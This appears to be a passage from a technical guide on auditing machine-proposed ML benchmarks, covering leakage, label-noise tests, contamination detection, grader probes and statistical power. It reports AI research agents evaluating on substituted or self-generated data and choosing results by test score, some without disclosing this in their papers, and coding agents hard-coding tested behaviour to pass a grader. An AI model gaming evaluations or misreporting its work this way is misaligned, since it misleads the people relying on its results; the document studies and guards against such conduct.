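Splitting medical images at random can also leak test data. Suppose a benchmark contains scans of 100 patients, with 50 image slices per patient, and asks solvers to train a tumour detector. The proposer's script randomly assigns 80% of the 5,000 slices to training and the rest to testing. For a typical test slice, about 39 of the same patient's other 49 slices will be in the training set. Neighbouring slices look very similar and usually have the same diagnosis, so the detector can do well by recognising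 the patient. Its test score will then overstate how well it would perform on new patients.

Every slice is a different file, so comparing hashes finds nothing. The script also passes the static analysis check on the order of operations, because it splits the data before doing anything else. The right test is to confirm that no patient number appears on both sides of the split. If the proposer has deleted the patient numbers, the reviewer can search for near-duplicates instead, but slices from distant parts of the same body may not look alike. The same problem arises with several recordings of one speaker or excerpts from one document.

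Later reviewers have more to read than MLE-STAR's checker did. The judge in *Frontis-MA1* also sees sample rows of the data, so it could notice a patient number or a monthly salary. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave a language model the papers, code and run logs of finished research projects, and the model was far more accurate with all three than with the papers alone. They told it to check whether the project had used test data for training, feature extraction or tuning, and whether the test took place only once, after training had ended. MLE-STAR's checker reads only the block that prepares the data, so it would miss the leak in a script that prepared its data correctly and then tuned its settings on the test set.

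### The label-noise test

Code review only works if the reviewer recognises the fault. Luo and colleagues also used a score-based test. They secretly changed some test labels at random, which limited how well any method could score without seeing the changed labels.

Suppose a researcher flips each label in a two-class test set with probability q, and a method has accuracy a on the true labels. The method agrees with the recorded label if it is right and the label is unchanged, or if it is wrong and the flip happens to match its error:

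expected score = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

With q = 0.2, this comes to 0.2 + 0.6a. Even a perfect method, with a = 1, has an expected score of only 80%. On 10,000 test items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. A score of 85% would be more than 12 standard errors above the limit, so it would be strong evidence that the method had access to the test labels.

The test is most sensitive when the method is accurate. A perfect method with access to a quarter of the test labels would score 85%. But a method with a true accuracy of 75% would score only 65% on the noisy labels, and would need access to about 43% of them to exceed the limit. The test also misses overlap between the training and test sets, because a copy of a test item in the training set doesn't show whether the researcher flipped that item's label in the test set.

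Luo and colleagues applied the test to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out a research project from the first idea to the finished paper. The task was to classify sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, for example that a sequence must contain exactly three triangles and have red in fourth place. The researchers invented the task so that it could not have been in the models' training data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, either in the validation and test sets only or in the training set as well, and ran each system 20 times. They did not tell either system about the noise, only that the best known score was 80% or 70%, which was the highest score possible with that much noise.

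Six of the 40 runs reported a score above the limit. Agent Laboratory had one, with 71% against a limit of 70%. The AI Scientist v2 had five, with one score of 80.3%, one of 97.5% and three of 100%. Luo and colleagues read the code and found that the systems had tested their methods on a subset of the data or on new data they had generated themselves. The limit applies only to the full set of noisy labels, and a system that generates its own data can give them clean labels. If the four highest scores had come from the full test set, they would be overwhelming evidence of a leak.

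Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system had looked at the test data. The substitutions were still a serious fault, especially because some of the finished papers did not mention them. Someone therefore has to find out what caused a score above the limit, just as they would for a hit from the AppSci-Bench scanner. A reviewer should first confirm that the solver was scored on all of the original test items. The finding covers two systems from 2025 on one artificial task, so it may not hold for newer agents.

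A reviewer could use the same method on a machine-proposed benchmark by making a copy with noisy labels and running a solver on it. In task 1 of the silent-bug benchmark, flipping 20% of the image labels would reduce the correct script's accuracy from 90% to a little over 72%. No legitimate patch could then reach the 88% pass mark, so the reviewer would need to investigate any solver that did. This check requires a full extra run, and it works only where the answers are labels that the reviewer can change without making the task look broken.

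### Selecting results by test score

A solver can also misuse a test set without seeing any labels. If it evaluates several methods on the test set and reports only the best score, that score is partly luck. Suppose five methods each have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. On a test set of 100 items, the best of the five will score about 84.7% on average. On 10,000 items, it will score about 80.5%, which is within normal chance variation, so the label-noise test would probably miss this kind of selection.

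Both systems try several versions of an experiment and use a language model to choose which one to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues tested directly whether test scores affect that choice. They took 20 projects and picked five versions from each, with the same ranking on the training, validation and test data. They then made a second set by reversing the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose from each set 200 times. A system that ignored the test scores would make about the same choices in both sets.

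| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

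The test scores clearly influenced both systems. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked version from the original set, but chose it in almost half of the trials once that version had the best test score.

The comparison shows that both systems used the test set to make choices, after which the test score is no longer an independent estimate. However, the reversed set is artificial, and a careful researcher might reasonably distrust a model that does well in validation and badly on the test, suspecting a bug. The experiment also doesn't show how much this use of the test set would raise the systems' published scores, which depends on the size of the test set and how many versions the system tries.

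A benchmark's grader should withhold the test score until the solver has submitted its final answer, and the solver should use separate validation data until then. A reviewer can check this in the grader's code and confirm it by counting the test evaluations in the logs. But if a solver can start a new session and submit again, each log may show only one evaluation even if the solver has had several.

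### Inferring contamination when the training data are secret

When a model's training data are public, a reviewer can search them for the test items with a tool like TRACER. But the developers of leading models usually keep their training data secret, so the reviewer must infer contamination from how the model behaves.

A recent date doesn't rule out contamination in a benchmark. A package written last week can't have been in an older model's training data, but the exercise or code it is based on may have been. *SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that programmers constantly copy and adapt existing code, so a recent file may contain much older material. A proposer can also reproduce a well-known exercise from its own training data without citing a source.

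SrDetection looks for signs that a model finds the exact wording of an item unusually easy. It takes a piece of code and has a language model write several versions that do the same thing, with different names for the functions and variables and with new test cases. It then measures how predictable each version is for the model under examination. The measure is perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(x(t) | everything before x(t)))

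Here T is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads), and P is the probability the model gives each token. A low perplexity means the model predicted the text well. SrDetection flags an item as leaked if the original has a lower perplexity than every rewritten version.

This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. When a model only returns text, SrDetection gives it the beginning of each version and measures how much of its continuation matches the actual continuation. It flags the item if the original version produces the closest match.

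Li, Fan and colleagues tested the method by continuing the training of two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on half of a set of code samples mixed with ordinary training text, so they knew which samples each model had seen. After one pass through the data, SrDetection with access to probabilities had F1 scores of 74.8 and 70.0 out of 100, compared with 52.4 and 65.9 for the best competing method. Without access to probabilities, its score for the 7-billion-parameter model was only 53.1, little better than guessing. That score rose to 82.1 after five passes, presumably because the model had memorised the samples more thoroughly.

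These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Before the extra training, the researchers removed every sample whose original version was already easier for the model than all the rewritten ones. This was meant to exclude samples the model had seen before, but it also excluded any unseen samples that happened to be easy in their original form. SrDetection would wrongly flag those samples, and a reviewer with a new benchmark has no way to remove them.

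Even the published accuracy of 70% to 75% is too low for judging a single task. In a benchmark of ten tasks, a detector with that accuracy would misjudge two or three on average. It would be more useful for comparing large groups of tasks, such as those based on public code and those based on private code.

Even with a better detector, an item can be easy for a model either because the model memorised it or because it learned the general skill. Di and colleagues note that methods based on a model's behaviour often have difficulty separating the two. A model trained on a lot of code is better at predicting conventional names. If the original calls a list of numbers "nums" and the rewritten version calls it "arr", the original may be easier to predict even if the model has never seen it. A detector can also miss a leak, because the original wording may be no easier to predict for a model that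 learned the solution from a paraphrase or from a discussion of the problem in another language.

The same goes for the missing gradient reset in task 1. If a solver has read hundreds of explanations of the bug but never the benchmark's own code, a detector that compares wordings should find nothing. In principle, researchers could test whether the explanations helped by training two copies of the solver, one with them and one without, and comparing scores. Li, Fan and colleagues could run a similar experiment because their models were small and open, but a reviewer can't do this with a closed commercial model.

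AppSci-Bench includes a more modest check that the agent does not recognise the public benchmark from which some tasks were adapted. An agent that names the source has almost certainly seen something about it in training, but the tasks may have been in the training data even if the agent can't name it, since a model can learn an answer without remembering where it came from. For a machine-proposed benchmark, replacing a suspect task is often easier than proving that it is contaminated.

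## Checking whether tasks can be passed without the skill

A task with no leak can still be trivial. A reviewer can check for this by submitting answers known to be right or wrong and comparing the grader's verdict with the correct one. Most of these probes only require running the grader, so they take much less compute than a round of solver attempts.

### Five probes for a single task

| Probe | Version for task 1 of the silent-bug benchmark | If it passes | If it fails |
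|---|---|---|---|
| Null agent | Submit the faulty script unchanged | The task is trivial | The grader rejects an attempt with no work in it |
| Simple rule | Add the gradient reset to every script without reading it | The answers are predictable | This rule doesn't work, though another might |
| Solver without the key input | Ask for a patch without showing the script | The answer comes from the instructions, from memory or from a lucky guess | The solver needs the script, or is too weak to tell |
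| Deliberately wrong answer | Leave the bug in and make each training step smaller | The grader accepts a patch that hides the symptom | The grader catches this particular mistake |
| Correct answer unlike the reference | Discard the old gradients by a different method | The grader accepts more than one right answer | The grader is too strict, and good solvers will lose marks |

On a sound task, only the correct answer in the last row should pass.

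A null agent can also act at random. *CogArena*, a benchmark in which models take part in psychology experiments, uses a script that presses a random valid key on every trial. In an early version, random pressing passed four of the scoring criteria too easily, so the researchers tightened two, replaced one and dropped one (*CogArena*, 2026). The script still averages 31.3 overall, partly because it gets full marks for reaching the end of each experiment, so a score of 35 is very little evidence that a model has the skills being tested.

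The simple rule matters most when there are few possible answers. Suppose seven of the ten ideas in Graveyard Bench were refuted ones. A solver that always answered "refuted" would then get 70% of the categories right. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how much of the gap between an uninformative answer and a perfect one a solver closes:

relative gain = (s − b) / (a − b)

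Here s is the solver's score, b is the score of the uninformative answer and a is the maximum. A solver that gets 85% of the categories right would have a relative gain of (85 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 0.5.

Withholding the key input tests whether the solver needs it. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a control that gets a description of a scene but must place an object without experimenting. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, had AI agents write benchmarks on database queries and tool use, then reran the cases without the database schema or the tool definitions. With the full input, the strongest model scored above the 60% target in 30 of the 32 benchmarks, so those were easy. Only the rerun without the schema or tool definitions can show whether they were also trivial.

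A program can produce many of the wrong answers used to test a grader. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on agents that use websites, takes a recording of a person completing each task and cuts it just before the last required step. The grader must pass the full recording and fail both the shortened one and an empty one. The shortened recording is a harder test than the empty one because it contains nearly all of the correct work.

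### The do-nothing agent on τ-bench

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known null-agent result. The paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist separates task validity (a solver can complete the task if and only if it has the skill) from outcome validity (the grader passes an attempt if and only if it completed the task). Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

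One of them was τ-bench (tau-bench), in which the solver acts as a customer-service agent. It talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database, and the grader compares the final database with the expected one. In 38% of the 50 airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that returned nothing passed all of these tasks and scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, which passed 35% of the airline tasks. The agent that returned nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks.

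These refusal tasks are reasonable, since a customer-service agent has to turn down forbidden requests. But the grader is flawed because it can't distinguish a refusal from silence.

Real solvers can score lower than the null agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored below the null agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with 30%. A solver that tries to help can fail a refusal task by making the forbidden change. Scoring refusal tasks separately from the others would show this, since the null agent passes all 19 refusal tasks and none of the other 31.

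Several groups have since repaired τ-bench. *SABER* (2025) corrected contradictory policies and vague instructions and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. The Princeton leaderboard's page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version that keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or dates in the past. The maintainers now mark the original as outdated. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, they released corrected tasks in March 2026 as part of a successor, τ³-bench. The company Future AGI reports more than 75 task fixes and quotes the maintainers' notes, which list incorrect expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints.

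All of these repairs fix mistakes in tasks, so they would not in themselves stop a null agent from passing a task that correctly calls for a refusal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows that a null agent can still pass some tasks in the original. It replayed a successful attempt through the released grader, then corrupted one database change and, separately, made a required answer wrong. The grader rejected both corrupted versions, but it passed an empty attempt on 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require no change and no reply. A grader can therefore do well on the wrong-answer probe even when some of its tasks fail the null-agent probe.

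One remedy is to pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and give credit only if the solver handles both correctly, so a null agent would fail every pair.

### The grader as part of the task

A solver's score depends on what the grader accepts, even if the instructions ask for something else, so a reviewer has to examine the two together. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an audit of an enterprise-scale benchmark using a null agent that repeated each task's instructions as its answer. Some graders gave the agent credit, and one gave it full marks because the grader searched for words that also appeared in the instructions. An empty answer would not have exposed that fault, since it contains no words to match. Jarmak doesn't report how many tasks were affected, so the audit doesn't show how common such faults are.

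In other cases, the solver does real work, but not the work described in the instructions. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked coding agents for a software library and let some of them use the grader during development without seeing its source code. Those agents scored nearly perfectly, but they had written the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demonstration program and left the library unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this with a no-op ablation, which replaces a component with code that does nothing to see whether the result depends on it. No answers had leaked, but the agents could pass without the library because the grader never checked it.

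Some properties of a grader can be tested without knowing the task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) lists several, including that grading must not change the state it examines, that two gradings of the same attempt must agree, and that the order in which the grader scores attempts must not affect the scores.

A reviewer that reads the grader's code first may adopt its definition of success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), which covers simulated robot tasks, avoids this by having an agent write down what the instruction requires before it considers the grader's conditions. The agent then stages scenes in which the two might conflict, and a separate reviewer sees the instruction, the images and the verdicts, but never the code. *TestJack* (2026) uses a similar method for coding benchmarks, where one agent writes new tests to expose wrong solutions that passed. Another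 agent checks the new tests against the instructions, because an auditor can also add requirements that the instructions don't contain.

### How well models write graders

In a machine-proposed benchmark, a model usually writes the grader too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models write graders for 222 tasks from six existing agent benchmarks. Each model got the instructions and the environment, but not the original grader or a reference solution. The researchers then ran the graders on 4,993 hidden answers: 1,566 correct ones, including solutions that took a different approach, and 3,427 wrong ones, including near misses and deliberate attacks on the grader.

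The main measure is normalized balanced accuracy:

score = (% of correct answers accepted) + (% of wrong answers rejected) − 100

A grader that accepts everything or rejects everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100. The models ranged from 10.6 to 62.1.

| Model | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
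| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 22.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

All 19 models' graders rejected wrong answers more reliably than they accepted correct ones. The gap was largest where the grader had to inspect a changed environment or a code patch, as in task 1. On code tasks, the graders accepted an average of 40.2% of the correct answers.

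Most of the wrongful rejections came from graders that rejected every answer to their task. These graders caused between 88% and 96% of the wrongful rejections in the detailed records for nine of the models. Running a reference solution once would expose such a grader. AutoBenchmark requires this run, so its proposer should make the mistake much less often than the raw figures would indicate. But a grader that accepts only the proposer's own solution would also pass this check, so the reviewer needs a second correct answer to catch it.

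Yin and colleagues traced the faults in 16 graders to conditions that the tasks didn't impose. One grader for a banking task omitted a permitted read-only query from its list of allowed tools, so it rejected all nine correct answers. In eight of the 16 cases, the model had tested its grader only on solutions that the faulty condition happened to allow. In the other eight, it submitted the grader even though no correct answer had passed in its tests. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases don't show how common each kind of failure is.

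In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to get better graders by changing the software around the model. Veritas gives the model a description of the evidence the grader will see, a library of rules that tasks often leave unstated, and nine principles for writing checks. The researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' official graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting a missing verdict as an error. With the same model throughout, Veritas scored 0.79 on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The best of seven ordinary agent frameworks scored 0.73 and 0.39. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own framework did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare them.

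Even with these additions, the graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Part of the reason may be that the framework has a model rewrite any grader that accepts the untouched starting state, but has no correct answer to reveal when a grader is too strict. The official graders more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from errors in the official graders, although Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks and answers where they had found such errors.

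The human checks in *Back to Basics* also suggest that graders err by being too strict. When one of its two graders passed an attempt and the other failed it, a human labeller agreed with the pass in 53 of 60 cases. The most useful of the five probes for a model-written grader is therefore probably the correct answer that differs from the reference. A proposer working from its own solution is also less likely to try this probe than any of the others.

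### Why the score can't identify the cause

Suppose a solver gets through a task by a shortcut, such as a leaked file, in a share e of its attempts. In a share s of the rest, it does the task correctly, and the environment and grader let a correct solution pass with probability v. Then:

pass rate = e + (1 − e) × s × v

A pass rate of 90% could come from an easy task with no shortcut and a working grader (e = 0, s = 0.9, v = 1), or from a harder task with a leak that the solver uses in 80% of its attempts (e = 0.8, s = 0.5, v = 1). A pass rate of 10% could come from a hard task (e = 0, s = 0.1, v = 1), or from a fairly easy one whose grader rejects seven out of eight correct solutions (e = 0, s = 0.8, v = 0.125).

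More attempts of the same kind give a more precise pass rate, but they don't separate the three quantities. To separate them, the reviewer has to vary one and see how the pass rate changes.

### Diagnosing task 1

Suppose a solver passes task 1 in all ten attempts, and the reviewer finds the proposer's patch in a folder left in by mistake. The unchanged script reaches 78% accuracy and fails, so the grader doesn't pass every submission.

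A reviewer can test a suspect file by removing it and rerunning the solver. If the solver's passes fall from ten out of ten to four out of ten, the file was probably responsible, because a difference that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the pass rate hadn't really changed. A fall to eight proves nothing, because a difference of that size would occur by chance nearly half the time. The reviewer should also rerun the reference solution without the file, in case the environment needs it for a legitimate purpose.

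Zhu and colleagues used this approach on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. Solvers' consistent success at making an application contact a forbidden server looked suspicious. The researchers found that solvers could contact the server directly, and blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%.

If the score doesn't change without the file, the solver may have memorised the bug. The reviewer can test this with two new tasks. The first puts the same bug into an unfamiliar script, and the second uses a bug of similar difficulty that nobody has described online. A solver that relies on remembered code should do worse on both tasks, while one that remembers only the bug should do worse only on the second.

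Jarmak calls the difference between a model's scores on public tasks and on matched unseen tasks the inflation gap, and cites studies that found gaps of up to eight points in arithmetic and 16 in question answering. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets, which is hard to rule out with a handful of coding tasks. The unseen tasks must also be free of the original leak. If the same script builds them, it may copy the proposer's patch into the folder again.

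The reviewer should rerun the reference solution, especially when solvers fail, because a solution that passed at release may fail later. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed. This lowered the measured success rate of the best open-source agent by 28 percentage points.

One run isn't enough for task 1, because training involves chance. The correct script averages 90% accuracy, and the pass mark is 88%. If the standard deviation across runs is one point, a correct patch fails about 2% of the time, and if it is two points, about 16%.

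A reference solution also tests only the path it takes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found faulty tools that the reference solutions never use. One tool for booking a rental car left the end time out of the stored reservation but included it in the confirmation message. Such a fault could cause a solver that took a different valid route to fail, so the reviewer should also run a second correct solution that takes another route.

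**Reading trajectories.** A trajectory is the full record of what a solver did. Before accepting a task, *HealthAgentBench* (2026) used a language model to help read trajectories from several frontier agents. It sent the task back if an agent had found an unintended shortcut or if the instructions allowed more than one reasonable answer.

A reviewer needs evidence that a leaked file affected the score, beyond the fact that the solver opened it. The audit method in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) links the exposed information to the solver's use of it and the credit that followed. *UserSWE* (2026) likewise treats a score as unreliable only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict. Reviewers should prefer full records to short summaries, because adding summaries to an automated audit gave mixed results in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026).

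Together, the four steps and the earlier probes give each cause its own pattern:

| Cause | Null agent and wrong patch | File removed | Fresh items | Reference solution | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer | Fail | Score falls | Lower, if they have no leak | Passes | The solver opens the file and copies the patch |
| Memorised bug | Fail | No change | Lower, especially with an unfamiliar bug | Passes | The solver names the bug almost at once |
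| Easy but sound | Fail | No change | Still high | Passes | The solver investigates and finds the bug |
| Lenient grader | At least one passes | No change | Still high | Passes | The solver passes without repairing the bug |
| Hard but sound | Fail | No change | Still low | Passes | The solver makes real mistakes |
| Broken | Usually fail | No change | Low if they share the fault | Fails, or passes while another correct patch fails | The grader rejects correct work |

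### Cases that stay ambiguous

A solver may open the leaked patch and then repair the script in its own way. Rerunning the task without the patch shows how often the solver can succeed on its own, but not whether it would have done so in that attempt.

A solver that quickly diagnoses a missing gradient reset may have memorised the bug or found it easy. If it then fails on an unfamiliar bug, that doesn't show it memorised the first, because the second may be harder. Having a few engineers attempt both tasks would help compare their difficulty, but such a small panel could only detect a large difference.

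A hard task can be difficult to tell from an impossible one even when the reference solution passes, because the proposer knew the answer when it wrote that solution. Suppose the reference solution sets a value that appears only in the proposer's notes. It passes every time, but every solver fails, and their trajectories show what look like ordinary wrong guesses. The reviewer can check for this by tracing each value in the reference solution to a file the solver can read. One success by a solver without access to the answer would show that the task is possible, but after repeated failures it could still be either hard or impossible.

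Two faults can also hide each other. If the grader accepts only the proposer's exact patch and that patch has leaked, solvers copy it and score 100%. Once the reviewer removes the leaked file, the score drops to zero and the task looks very hard, although the grader may be rejecting correct fixes. The reference solution still passes, so only a different correct patch would reveal the grader's fault. The reviewer should repeat the test with such a patch after every repair to the task.

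## Checking whether scores can separate methods

A benchmark with ten sound tasks and no leaks may still not show which of two methods is better. Both methods may pass nearly every task (a ceiling effect) or fail nearly every task (a floor effect). The benchmark may also have too few tasks, or scores may vary more between runs of the same method than between the two methods. A reviewer can detect some of these problems with arithmetic, before running any solver, if the proposer states the smallest difference the benchmark should detect.

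### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose method A has a true pass rate of 90% on some kind of task and method B has one of 80%. Each gets one attempt at n independent tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is:

SE = √[(pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)) / n]

Suppose method A has a true success rate of 90% and method B has one of 80%. With ten tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √[(0.09 + 0.16) / 10] = 0.158, or about 16 points, which is larger than the true difference of 10 points. A would score higher in about 62% of such comparisons and B in about 16%, and the rest would be ties.

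Researchers often plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of tasks each method must then attempt is:

n = 7.85 × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)²

Separating a score of 90% from 80% takes about 200 tasks, and separating 98% from 97% takes about 3,800. Scores vary less near the ceiling, but the gap is ten times smaller, and the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap.

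These formulas assume that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that error bars based on this assumption are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. For example, if a solver passes ten tasks out of ten, the usual formula gives its score a standard error of zero, but an exact calculation shows that its true pass rate could be as low as 69%.

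The tasks must also be independent. A proposer could easily write 20 tasks and make ten versions of each by changing names and numbers. If the outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.5, those 200 tasks carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 36 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on measuring changes in model behaviour, estimates uncertainty by resampling questions while keeping all paraphrases of a question together.

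Ranking several methods is harder than comparing two. Ten methods form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two apparent differences. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about their order require both this correction and a question-by-question comparison of the models' answers.

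### Same tasks, repeated runs

Matching answers in this way is called pairing, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to do it for language models. When both methods attempt the same tasks, those that both pass or both fail don't contribute to the difference. If only A passes a share u of the tasks and only B passes a share v, the standard error is:

SE = √[(u + v − (u − v)²) / n]

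If the methods' outcomes are unrelated, then u = 0.18 and v = 0.08 in the example, and the standard error on ten tasks is still 16 points. If A passes everything that B passes, then u = 0.10 and v = 0, and the standard error falls to 9.5 points. Real pairs of methods usually fall between these two cases.

| True pass rates | Tasks needed if outcomes are unrelated | Tasks needed if A passes everything B passes |
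|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 | About 70 |
| 95% and 90% | About 430 | About 150 |
| 98% and 97% | About 3,800 | About 780 |

For pass/fail results, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two methods disagree and calculates how likely a split at least that uneven would be if each method were equally likely to win. Five wins to none gives a p-value of 0.0625, and six to none gives 0.031. With one run on each of ten tasks, the smallest gap that reaches the usual 5% threshold is therefore 60 points, from six wins and no losses. Partial credit, which AutoBenchmark uses in its ten-task benchmarks, can reveal smaller differences.

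Repeating the runs helps if much of the noise comes from randomness in the solvers. With n tasks and K runs per task, the squared standard error of a paired difference is (T + R/K) / n, where T measures how much the methods' true difference varies between tasks and R measures how much their results vary between runs of the same task. If A has a 90% chance of passing every task and B has an 80% chance, then T = 0, and running ten tasks 20 times each is as precise as running 200 tasks once each. But if A always passes the same nine tasks and B always passes the same eight, then R = 0, and extra runs add no precision.

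Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used millions of answers to estimate the noise between runs and the noise from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, the noise between runs was typically larger, so averaging several runs can add a lot of statistical power. When discussing the collection of more responses, Jarmak cites an example from Miller in which the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

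However, repeated runs only show which method is better on these particular tasks. Ten tasks are still a small sample of silent training bugs, no matter how often a solver attempts them. Repeating runs is also slow for agent benchmarks, where a single attempt can take many hours.

### Which tasks carry information

A gap of one point near the ceiling can reflect the same difference in ability as a much larger gap on harder tasks. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models this by placing solvers and tasks on one scale. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a solver passes an item is:

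P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the solver's ability and b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which a solver has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination a sets how steeply the probability of passing rises around that point. Researchers usually fix the scale so that abilities in the panel have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

An item's information measures how much its result narrows the estimate of θ:

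I = a²P(1 − P)

A solver with ability θ = 1 has a 50% chance of passing an item with discrimination a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, so the item's information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. If the item instead has b = −3, the solver passes 99.75% of the time and the information is 0.0055, about 100 times less. An item with b = 5 is equally uninformative, because the solver fails it 99.75% of the time.

The standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Ten items with b = 1 give a standard error of 0.42, but ten with b = −3 give 4.2, which is larger than the whole range of abilities in a typical panel.

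On items with b = 1, this solver passes 50% of the time and a slightly better one, with θ = 1.5, passes 68% of the time. About 115 tasks are enough to separate them with 80% power if their outcomes are otherwise unrelated. On items with b = −3, they pass 99.75% and 99.88% of the time, and separating them takes about 17,000 tasks.

A proposer therefore needs tasks whose difficulty is close to the ability of the solvers being ranked. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built harder versions of the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. Their program, TASTE, samples a sequence of tool calls and writes a task around it. A verifier agent then tries to solve the task using jumbled, incomplete hints from the solution, to confirm that the task can be solved. Finally, the program makes the task harder, for example by making the simulated customer vaguer or adding misleading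 database records. Google's Gemini-3-Flash had success rates of 82% to 94% on the original tasks and 28% to 61% on the new ones.

That drop shows that the new tasks leave room for improvement, but not that they rank solvers well. The airline part has only 50 tasks. If two solvers have pass rates near 50% and their outcomes are independent, the rates must differ by about 28 percentage points for a single run to detect the difference with 80% power.

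High information also doesn't show that a benchmark measures the right skill. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. BBQ's accuracy score is meant to measure social bias, but it ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. They also used a simpler response model, with only a difficulty for each item, and warn that its assumption of a single underlying ability probably doesn't hold for every benchmark.

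### When there are too few solvers

Fitting the two-parameter model requires results from many solvers of different ability, because it involves estimating discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) for every item and ability (θ) for every solver. Writing more tasks doesn't help, because each one adds two unknowns. Running one solver 50 times doesn't help either, because it gives an accurate pass rate at only one level of ability.

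A new machine-proposed benchmark rarely has enough solvers to show how well its tasks separate methods. In AutoBenchmark, two solvers and one held-out model attempt each version. If the strongest model passes a task and the other two fail, the task may have high discrimination, or the strongest model may have been lucky. If all three pass, the data don't show whether the task is slightly too easy or far too easy.

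The model that estimates only each item's difficulty needs less data, but it assumes that every item separates solvers equally well, so it can't be used to find items that don't. A reviewer with three or four solvers would do better to pick solvers of clearly different ability, run each several times and compare their pass rates on each task. A task that the weakest solver repeatedly passes and the strongest repeatedly fails deserves a closer look, whatever its estimated parameters.

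### Discrimination in two machine-built collections

Pass rates and discrimination are misleading if broken questions remain in the data, because a question with a wrong answer key can look very hard. In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues therefore first removed invalid questions with automatic checks, which cut the collection from 16,669 questions to 14,893. They then calculated difficulty and discrimination from the answers of a panel of models (ten in most subjects) to the remaining questions that a program could score.

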